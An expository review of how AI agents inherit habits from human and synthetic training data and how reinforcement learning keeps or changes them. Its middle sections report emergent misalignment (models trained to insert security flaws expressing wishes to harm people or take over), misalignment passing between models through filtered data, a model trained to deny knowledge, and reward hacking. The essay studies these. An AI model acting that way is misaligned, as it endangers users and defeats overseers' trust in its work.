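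Take an agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps. If it recovers at once from every mistake, an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 steps go wrong. Now suppose that it never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the terms for this case: with error rate ε and T steps, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all t gives

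T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε,

or about 10.9 wrong steps out of 50. With 100 steps, the averages are 1 and 37.2. Doubling the length of the job doubles the damage for the agent that recovers and more than triples it for the one that doesn't.

A later result makes imitation look less fragile. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic penalty used for language models. They found that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, because this training can limit the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the trajectory. The example above held the error rate per step fixed, however long the demonstrations were. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators fell no further behind the expert on longer runs.

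But Foster and colleagues assume that the model can represent the expert's way of acting exactly, and that the total score stays within the same range however long the task is. They also found that quadratic growth can return when every step counts towards the score and the expert acts partly at random. Office workers fit these assumptions badly, since they vary from day to day and act on things the model can't see, such as a phone call with purchasing.

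The ability to recover from mistakes matters in either analysis, and it can be taught. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and repeat the process. The number of extra wrong steps over T steps is then roughly at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into and u is the most wrong steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a clerk could always repair a mistake within two steps, this would be 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 wrong step in the example. The drawback is that someone has to review the agent's attempts and comment on its mistakes.

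Ordinary demonstrations rarely show people noticing and correcting mistakes, particularly if developers keep only successful demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier projects limited a model's ability to notice and correct its own errors by requiring flawless demonstrations. Their open project for training agents to operate a computer through its screen, *OpenCUA*, accepted recordings with mistakes in them. The model is not trained on the faulty steps, but the reasoning attached to later steps can mention what went wrong.

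According to *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), agents that work through a screen still struggle to notice and repair their own errors. Most existing training data on recovery covers mistakes that show up immediately, such as an invalid click. If an agent picks the wrong invoice, the mistake may not show up until ten steps later, and the agent then has to work out how far back to go. The researchers generated a dataset of 800,000 samples with long failures and recoveries. Fine-tuning a model on this dataset improved the model's robustness and its success on two tests of computer use.

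When an agent can't back out of the wrong invoice, the weakness comes at least partly from how developers selected the records. Clerks back out of wrong invoices all the time, so the agent didn't inherit the weakness from them, and someone who knew only how clerks fail would have no reason to expect it.

### Actions without reasons

Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 computer tasks that people carried out on their own machines, averaging 18.6 steps each. Their software recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard, and merged thousands of small movements into actions such as a click or a typed sentence. It used screenshots from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already on the right button would have revealed the answer.

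A model trained directly on these screens and actions completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasons. For each step, Claude compared the screens before and after to judge whether the action was correct, then wrote a train of thought leading to the person's action. The researchers' largest model eventually reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. They also changed other parts of the training recipe, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of adding reasons.

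Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, provide a better comparison. They took recordings of AI models doing command-line work, hid the models' written reasoning, and trained another model to reconstruct it from the earlier history and the action taken. A further model checked whether each reconstruction agreed with the history and could plausibly lead to that action. They then fine-tuned a small model on different versions of the recordings and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

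| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 18.35% |
| Actions without reasoning | 3.33% |
| Actions with reconstructed reasoning | 26.96% |
| Actions with original reasoning | 28.46% |

Training on actions alone, without the reasoning behind them, made the model far worse than no training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it tends to teach what an action looks like rather than when to choose it. Reconstructing the reasoning worked less well elsewhere, where it recovered 68% of the benefit of the original reasoning, averaged over eight measures. It lowered the score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, because the models sometimes failed to submit a final answer.

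Reasons aren't always necessary, though. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to infer a user's action from two consecutive screens, then applied it to online tutorials to produce 53,125 trajectories. Fine-tuning on the screens and inferred actions alone raised success on OSWorld by up to 11 percentage points. It is unclear why bare actions helped here. Clicks may need less explanation than long commands, but the 4.4% result in *OpenCUA* also came from clicks.

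Human records don't include the person's original reasoning, so a reconstruction can't be compared with it. A check can show that a reconstructed reason is consistent with the record, but not that it was the person's own. If a clerk phoned someone to confirm a price in an old message, the recording would not include the call. A model reconstructing the clerk's reasons would probably write that the message was enough to establish the price. An agent trained on many such examples could learn to trust old messages without checking them, even though the clerks did check.

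### Human and synthetic demonstrations of the same tasks

Robotics research has a comparison between human and synthetic data that is missing for office work. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a robot-control model on human demonstrations and another on synthetic ones, using 50 demonstrations per task for 29 simulated tasks in both cases. People produced the human demonstrations by steering the robot arm remotely. A program produced the synthetic ones using scripted movements and the exact position of every object, and the language model GPT-5.5 revised its plan after failures. The researchers kept only successful synthetic attempts. The model trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the one trained on synthetic demonstrations.

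The program's movements were jerkier than people's. On one group of ten tasks, it sent commands at or near the robot's limit in about 16% of frames, compared with 3% for people. Before any fine-tuning, the model also predicted the program's movements less accurately than people's. The researchers therefore limited the program to human speeds and used it to make new demonstrations. The commands at the limit disappeared, and the model predicted the program's movements slightly better than the human ones. But success on these tasks rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, while human demonstrations gave 97.8%.

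Making the movements smoother closed just 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap. Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the path and the choice of grip might explain some of the rest. A lack of variety is a less likely cause, because the synthetic demonstrations of each task varied about as much as the human ones. Something about how people did these tasks made their demonstrations much better to learn from, but it doesn't show up in the obvious measurements.

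This result doesn't show that human records are generally better. The program was a fairly crude demonstrator that succeeded in 74% of attempts, while developers of office agents can use strong models as teachers. The advantage also nearly disappeared after reinforcement learning, which raised the model trained on synthetic demonstrations to 96.0%.

### Copying a kind of person

An agent can also pick up a habit without copying the particular steps. Marks and colleagues call their account of this the persona selection model. To predict an email well, a base model has to represent something about its writer, such as how careful they are and what they want. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Further training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system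 behaves.

On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and training makes the model more like whoever would have given that response. Work records from careless clerks could therefore make an agent careless even in jobs the records never covered.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to put security flaws into its answers to simple programming requests. The model then sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It seems to have learned more than the behaviour it was shown, perhaps because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways.

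In a similar but harmless case, a model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and the 1880s. A writer who uses such names is more likely to have lived in the nineteenth century.

Developers can prevent some of this spread with inoculation prompting. They keep the insecure code in the training examples but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for it. A model trained this way does not become broadly misaligned. In terms of personas, a programmer who writes insecure code on request is merely following instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write such code only when asked, but this wouldn't explain why the original training affected conversations without any code.

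In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger after training of this kind. Artificially increasing it produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. It also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training therefore seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from human writing, which is good evidence of inheritance. But the pattern is linked to a type of character, and the experiments didn't involve ordinary sloppiness at work.

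### How complete is the persona account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has no goals of its own, and any apparent goal belongs to the character it simulates. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the character. In between, training could create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. In their example, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to simulate a liar. It could also switch, for this topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would mislead the user even though no simulated character had lied.

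An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that finished models are no longer pure predictors of text. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a very harmful one, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the message. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave both sides about equal probability. Further training had evidently changed how the model continues other people's text, which the persona account doesn't obviously predict. Marks and colleagues say that several of the views they consider could explain the change.

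Marks and colleagues also expect that much more reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that no character in the training text has, although they hadn't noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025. Some critics argue that such training will gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles nobody in the original text. Marks and colleagues could still call the result a descendant of a persona, but knowledge of human characters would then be a poor guide to what it does.

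Another criticism is that the account can be made to fit almost any result. Most people who write insecure code do so out of ignorance or haste. If the model had stayed harmless outside programming, a supporter could have said that it had learned to simulate an ordinary bad programmer. Defenders reply that the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. In about a sixth of them, the code gives every user of the machine full access to a file, although nobody asked for this. They add that the account requires only an increase in malicious behaviour, which remains rare overall. This is a reasonable defence of the particular example, but the general criticism still has force because much of the evidence consists of known results explained afterwards. Predictions recorded before an experiment would be much more convincing.

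Critics also doubt that the likeness to people is as striking as Marks and colleagues suggest. They argue that any useful system that handles human text about as well as people do will seem somewhat human. Agents also work in ways that no person does, such as writing a whole file in one pass without tiring, or starting each session with no memory of the last one except some notes. Defenders of the comparison reply that much of what a model can do depends on whose text it learned from. A model trained on the writings of another species could learn the same chemistry, but it couldn't predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. Both sides may be right about different patterns, since an agent's knowledge of chemistry would be a case of convergence, while its sense of what a colleague would find rude is probably inherited.

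The persona account is weakest at explaining errors. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes few educated adults would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, which they compare to an author who writes that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. That is plausible, but it means the persona account mainly predicts what an agent will try to do and is much less useful for predicting where it will fail.

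### Habits that pass from model to model

Besides second-hand human habits, a student model can pick up habits from its teacher that no person ever had. In the robot experiment, the student fine-tuned on the jerky synthetic demonstrations typically sent commands near the robot's limit in about 13% of frames, compared with 16% for the program and 3% for humans.

A developer can see a habit like this in the training data and try to filter it out. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that some traits pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its output even when the data shows no sign of them. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The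 original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the student did so more than 60% of the time. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

More worryingly, emergent misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The researchers had a teacher that was misaligned from training on insecure code generate numbers, then removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

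The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely related ones. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the trait. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from identical weights, a small enough training step on any output from the teacher can't move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer. The numbers therefore don't seem to contain a message that any model could read. Putting them in a model's context without training on them had no effect either.

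These experiments also tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal or a general tendency towards harmful answers. It is not yet known whether a work habit such as skipping a check would pass between models in the same way. If it did, a developer who trained a new agent on the output of an older one built from the same base model couldn't rely on removing the habit by deleting every trajectory with a skipped check. Using a teacher from another model family should largely prevent traits from passing through data that doesn't visibly show them, but the student would still learn from any habits that remained visible in the teacher's work.

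## What reinforcement learning keeps and what it changes

After fine-tuning on demonstrations, an agent works roughly as its demonstrators did. In reinforcement learning, it practises on its own and a grader scores the results. Whether an inherited habit survives depends mainly on how it affects the score and whether the agent ever tries anything else.

### Learning from a group of attempts

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) traces the method of comparing several attempts at the same task to the paper on the mathematical language model DeepSeekMath, which introduced it to reduce the resources needed for training. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will score. This method uses the average score of the attempts instead.

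For the overdue invoice, one round of training might go like this:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the accounting system.
2. The grader gives an attempt 1 point if the ledger is right and the supplier has received a reply, and 0 points otherwise. Say that four attempts succeed.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25, from each score. Each success then has an "advantage" of +0.75, and each failure has one of −0.25.
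4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the actions in the successful attempts become more probable and the actions in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Each adjustment increases Σ Aᵢ log p(τᵢ), where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i and p(τᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to its actions in that attempt. Fine-tuning on demonstrations increases the same sum, but with every Aᵢ set to 1 and with trajectories that someone else produced.

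If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 16 attempts, this probability is almost 100% for a task that the model solves half the time, but only 15% for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The model therefore learns nothing from most groups of attempts at very hard or very easy tasks.

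The method also gives every action in an attempt the same push, whether or not it affected the outcome. An apology in the final email is reinforced as much as the check that caught the wrong price. If apologies are equally common in successes and failures, the pushes on them cancel out over many groups. But if attempts that include the price check also tend to include an apology, perhaps because careful people in the training data were polite, training could strengthen both habits.

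A short calculation shows what happens to a habit that does matter. Let q be the probability that the agent asks purchasing to confirm a price rather than overwriting the order, and let a and b be the success rates after asking and after overwriting. The average score is qa + (1 − q)b. If z is the model's underlying preference for asking, with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then the average score changes with z at the rate

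q(1 − q)(a − b).

The direction in which reward pushes a model depends only on which action scores better. Text prediction would keep a model asking 40% of the time if the clerks in its records asked that often. If asking leads to success 90% of the time and overwriting 60%, reward pushes the model towards always asking. If the grader checks only the ledger and both actions score equally, the average push is zero and the model can keep its inherited rate of 40%, apart from random drift. If overwriting scores better, say because purchasing often answers after the time limit, the agent learns to stop asking. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.

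The factor q(1 − q) makes rare habits hard to strengthen. With the success rates above, the rate is 0.072 when the agent asks 40% of the time and 0.0003 when it asks once in a thousand attempts, about 240 times lower. In practice the problem is worse, because an agent that asks so rarely may go through hundreds of groups without asking once.

### A game with a known right answer

These effects are hard to study in a commercial model because nobody outside the developer knows what its training text contained. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by writing all the training text themselves. They created a small text game where obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the way out of a room. Each obstacle has two tools next to it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the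 hammer does nothing. In a few rooms the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure looks the same, so a player whose key has failed can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

For a fairly reliable rule, the lock has changed in 5% of rooms. If it has changed, the key is certain to fail k times in a row. If it hasn't, this happens with probability 0.2ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

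π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

This gives 0.05/0.24 = 21% after one failure, 0.05/0.088 = 57% after two and 0.05/0.0576 = 87% after three. With one try left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, about 44%. A player who wants to win should therefore try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

The player in the training text was instead a program that switched tools with a probability equal to its belief, so after one failure it reached for the hammer 21% of the time. The researchers trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million of these games, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer. The third row is for a less reliable rule, where the lock has changed in 30% of rooms.

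| Situation | Ideal belief | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% changed, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% changed, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% changed, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

The base models copied the hedging in their records almost exactly, as the math of text prediction implies. Training on reward then turned the hedging into decisions. The models switched less where switching was premature and more where it helped, although reward might have been expected to make them switch too rarely, since the key wins most games. On new problems, this training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and perfect play. The models' choices no longer matched the ideal beliefs, because they were rewarded for winning and not for well-calibrated bets.

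### When the better action is rare

The researchers next made the right switch rarer in the training text. They replaced most of the games with games by a "late" player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mix, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the text were switches after two failures. The reward and the practice tasks stayed the same.

When the text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. At roughly 1 in 116, 10 of 30 did. At 1 in 232 or less, none of 90 runs learned it within the original budget of 102,400 attempts. Training even cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

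This experiment fits the definition of inheritance closely, since it varied the records while keeping the task and reward fixed. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on 1 switch in 23 and one trained on 1 in 232 differed by about 4 percentage points in how often they switched after two failures. Reinforcement learning widened this gap, so that most runs starting from the first model learned to switch and none starting from the second did.

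The model also tended to learn to switch tools either everywhere or nowhere. Across nine pairs of obstacles and tools, it learned to switch on none in 138 of 210 runs and on all nine in 53. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned from successes on the other obstacles a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

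The expected number of successful groups in a run predicts whether the model will learn the switch, and researchers can calculate it from the base model before training starts. A group of attempts at a problem is successful if at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. If a single attempt at problem i does this with probability qᵢ, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over all groups in the run gives the expected number. The chance of learning the switch was even at about 35 successful groups, about one in ten at 10, and about nine in ten at 80.

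The count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. In groups of four, 102,400 attempts cover 25,600 problems, and the lock has changed in about 1,280 of them. In groups of 256, they cover only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20, so a run should have at most about 20 successful groups. Nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned it.

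It also explains the 90 failures. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions and runs had four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 that the count had predicted. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that half of the runs would need about 40 times the budget to learn a switch ten times rarer still. So when an agent keeps an inherited habit that lowers its reward, its developer may simply not have given it enough practice to find the alternative.

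### Does reward teach anything new?

The game is relevant to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of counting as solved when k is 128. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

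Training can make a model more likely to solve problems on the first attempt but reduce the number it can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while a trained version solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% on average and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model 70%.

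*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. The paper concluded that the training made good solutions easier to find but didn't create new ones, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

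Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. The researchers used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. That is a small sample, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

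*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports this view with models whose training text is known. The models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text and worked answers. Reinforcement learning then amplified one style of answer from the mixture and nearly eliminated the others. It could similarly reduce people's varied ways of doing a task to one, though the model would still have inherited that one from people.

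The opposing evidence comes largely from tasks that combine simpler skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that needed two operations in a row. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had never seen, solved problems with more than two operations, and transferred this ability to another task for which it knew only the basic skills. Training the model to predict text on the same data had none of these effects.

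Longer training also seems to matter. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained models for much longer than usual on varied tasks. The trained models beat their base models even at large k, and solved some problems that the base models failed on every attempt. The gains were larger with longer training and depended strongly on the base model's competence at the task. In NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving in both pass@1 and pass@k over more than 3,000 training steps, and its answers shared fewer word sequences with its pretraining text. By comparison, one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps.

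Other studies of combined skills have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, and its success rate on unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper suggests that a programmer can combine two simulations by merging their code, whereas the mathematical problems required new steps of reasoning. The programming model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

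In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When they instead fine-tuned the model repeatedly on its own correct attempts, it improved quickly, then stopped improving, and often took invalid shortcuts. The results of reinforcement learning also depended on how the pretraining text had organised the simple steps. The resulting method seems to be new in the sense that it combines steps from the pretraining text in a way the base model almost never did.

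### When each side is right

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the result depends on what the base model can already do. Qu measures this by full-solution support and primitive coverage. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, which can be estimated by pass@k at a large k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each necessary step when told which step to take. In the invoice example, an agent has good coverage if it can search messages, correct an order and release a payment on request, even if it never does all three in the right sequence by itself.

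If both measures are high, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing solutions, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model can do each step but rarely completes the whole task, training may teach it a new combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If it can't do one of the steps, rewarding final results is unlikely to help, so developers need to teach that step another way.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, one rotating the string and the other changing its first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small models differently, then gave them the same reinforcement learning on problems that mixed the operations. The table shows success on the first attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

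| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

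The two Qwen models knew both operations perfectly, but they never produced a complete solution in the tests before reinforcement learning, and they learned nothing from the training. Gemma did equally badly in those tests but did learn. Qu's training logs show that it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. A developer who relied on the test results would have wrongly predicted that Gemma would fail too.

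Amplification and new learning can appear in the same model. After training on 300 mixed examples, Qwen3-1.7B could already solve 89% of problems within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning mainly improved its success rate on the first attempt. After training on 100 mixed examples, it could solve only 18% within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 48%.

The case for measuring primitive coverage separately is weaker, and Qu acknowledges that this measure hasn't yet added predictive power. Models that had practised only rotation and then seen 300 mixed examples still failed almost every time when asked only to change the digit. Yet they changed it correctly within some complete solutions, and they improved with reinforcement learning. An agent can apparently do a step as part of a job even if it can't do that step alone when asked, so testing skills one by one could underestimate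 the agent.

Other experiments suggest that a few complete examples help a lot. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained directly with reinforcement learning on strings of four operations stayed below 3%. Fine-tuning on combined examples first brought models to 40% and 48% on two versions of the task, and reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than training on separate skills improved the combination. This suggests training an office agent on whole cases, from complaint to reply, rather than on searches and payments separately.

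### The same reward with different starting habits

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave the same reinforcement learning to versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with different starting habits. The models worked on problems in a small arithmetic system whose numbers had unfamiliar names. In some problems, they had to find the result of several steps from a starting number, and in others they had to find the starting number from the result. Before this training, demonstrations had taught one group of models to reason forwards from the start, another to reason backwards from the result, and a third to use either method at random.

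All three groups solved about 80% of short problems after fine-tuning, then received reinforcement learning on the same longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. Each of these two groups improved on problems that suited its method but made essentially no progress on the others. The models that had seen both methods learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95%.

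This is direct evidence that a habit can survive reinforcement learning even when it lowers the score. The forward-only models kept reasoning forwards because they had no other method. When demonstrations had taught both methods, reinforcement learning quickly stopped the models from choosing between them at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any of their runs, although these lasted at most 1,000 steps and included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

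Counting how often an agent uses a method before and after training can be misleading here. When the researchers made 90% of the practice problems suited to forward reasoning, the mixed models came to reason forwards about 90% of the time. The models were choosing a method to fit each problem, but someone who looked only at the total could conclude that reward had strengthened a general preference for forward reasoning.

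Some inherited patterns therefore survive reinforcement learning and others don't. A habit that doesn't affect the score can persist because training doesn't discourage it. A harmful habit can also persist if the model rarely tries an alternative, but it is likely to disappear if a familiar alternative exists. For example, a company's records may contain thousands of cases in which clerks trusted an old price and only a handful in which they checked it. Those few cases could largely determine whether an agent learns to check.

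### What changed in a working agent

These experiments used puzzles, but Raoof and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changed an agent that repairs software. The 8-billion-parameter agent had first learned from trajectories generated by a GLM model. It then practised on programming-contest problems rewritten as single functions with automatic tests. Each training step used 64 problems with eight attempts each, and the run took about 46 hours on 24 high-end chips. The researchers tested the agent before and after the run on 100 real software faults, with three attempts at each.

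| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Phrases that signal self-correction | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tokens of explicit thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 |

The agent explored more and persisted for longer. It fixed 18 faults that it had failed to fix before, and failed on only one that it had previously fixed. These gains transferred from rather different practice, since the contest problems didn't involve searching through large projects.

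Some of these increases are smaller than they look. Explicit thinking more than doubled, but it still made up less than 1% of what the agent wrote. Self-correction rose by 81% per attempt but only about 38% per message, because the attempts were longer. The agent's error rate per tool call also rose slightly, from 31.6% to 35.8%.

The gain seems to have come mainly from finishing more attempts. The success rate rose from 19% to 33% when unfinished attempts were counted as failures, but fell from 65% to 54% among attempts that produced a score. These figures imply that the share of attempts with a score roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. The researchers explain that the agent completed many harder tasks on which it had previously run out of time. They looked for reward hacking, such as ending attempts early to collect a reward, and found no evidence of it.

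When the researchers trained the same starting model in the same way on a set of freelance tasks, with a language model as verifier, the agent's habits changed in the opposite direction. It used 11% fewer turns, 8% fewer tool calls and 42% fewer thinking tokens, and it corrected itself 59% less often. Its score on a test of financial research also rose, from 17% to 22%. On one task, it succeeded in 12 turns, while the untrained agent had used 113.

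In the notation for inheritance, this experiment kept the records D fixed and changed the training tasks and reward R. The results suggest that how much an agent explores and corrects itself depends heavily on R. However, the two sets of tests must have contained very different tasks, which makes the comparison less reliable. The same starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in one set and 19.7 times in the other. Each set of behaviour measurements also covers only one trained agent, although three near-identical runs scored within about two points of each other on contest problems.

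Late in the run on contest problems, the agent's tendency to explore became excessive. It replaced useful tool calls with long stretches of thinking, and about 80% of attempts ran out of time. The average training reward fell from a peak of 0.51 to about 0.14, so the researchers kept a version saved before the collapse. How long developers train an agent and which version they release can therefore affect its habits as much as the records do.

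Reinforcement learning did little for a model that had not first been trained on suitable demonstrations. When applied directly to Qwen3-8B, the same base model, it raised the average over three tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%, and success at repairing software fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. When applied to the fine-tuned model, it raised the same average from 15.1% to 21.7%. This fits the puzzle experiments, in which reward worked only when the model already succeeded sometimes.

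### From toy models to commercial agents

The models in the key-and-hammer game had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, so even the largest was about 94 times smaller than the software agent. The only part of the result that surely applies to larger models is that the algorithm has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group gets the same score. But developers can get round this with partial credit for intermediate steps, or with demonstrations of the missing behaviour.

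The threshold of 35 successful groups probably doesn't carry over to other settings. It rose two- to threefold when the researchers lowered the learning rate or used a simpler optimiser. They detected no effect of model size among the sizes they tested, but their formula failed to predict results for a size they had left out when fitting it. Learning may also be sudden and complete only in a game like this one, where every obstacle follows the same pattern. An office has many kinds of exception, and learning to confirm a changed price might not teach an agent to question a changed bank account.

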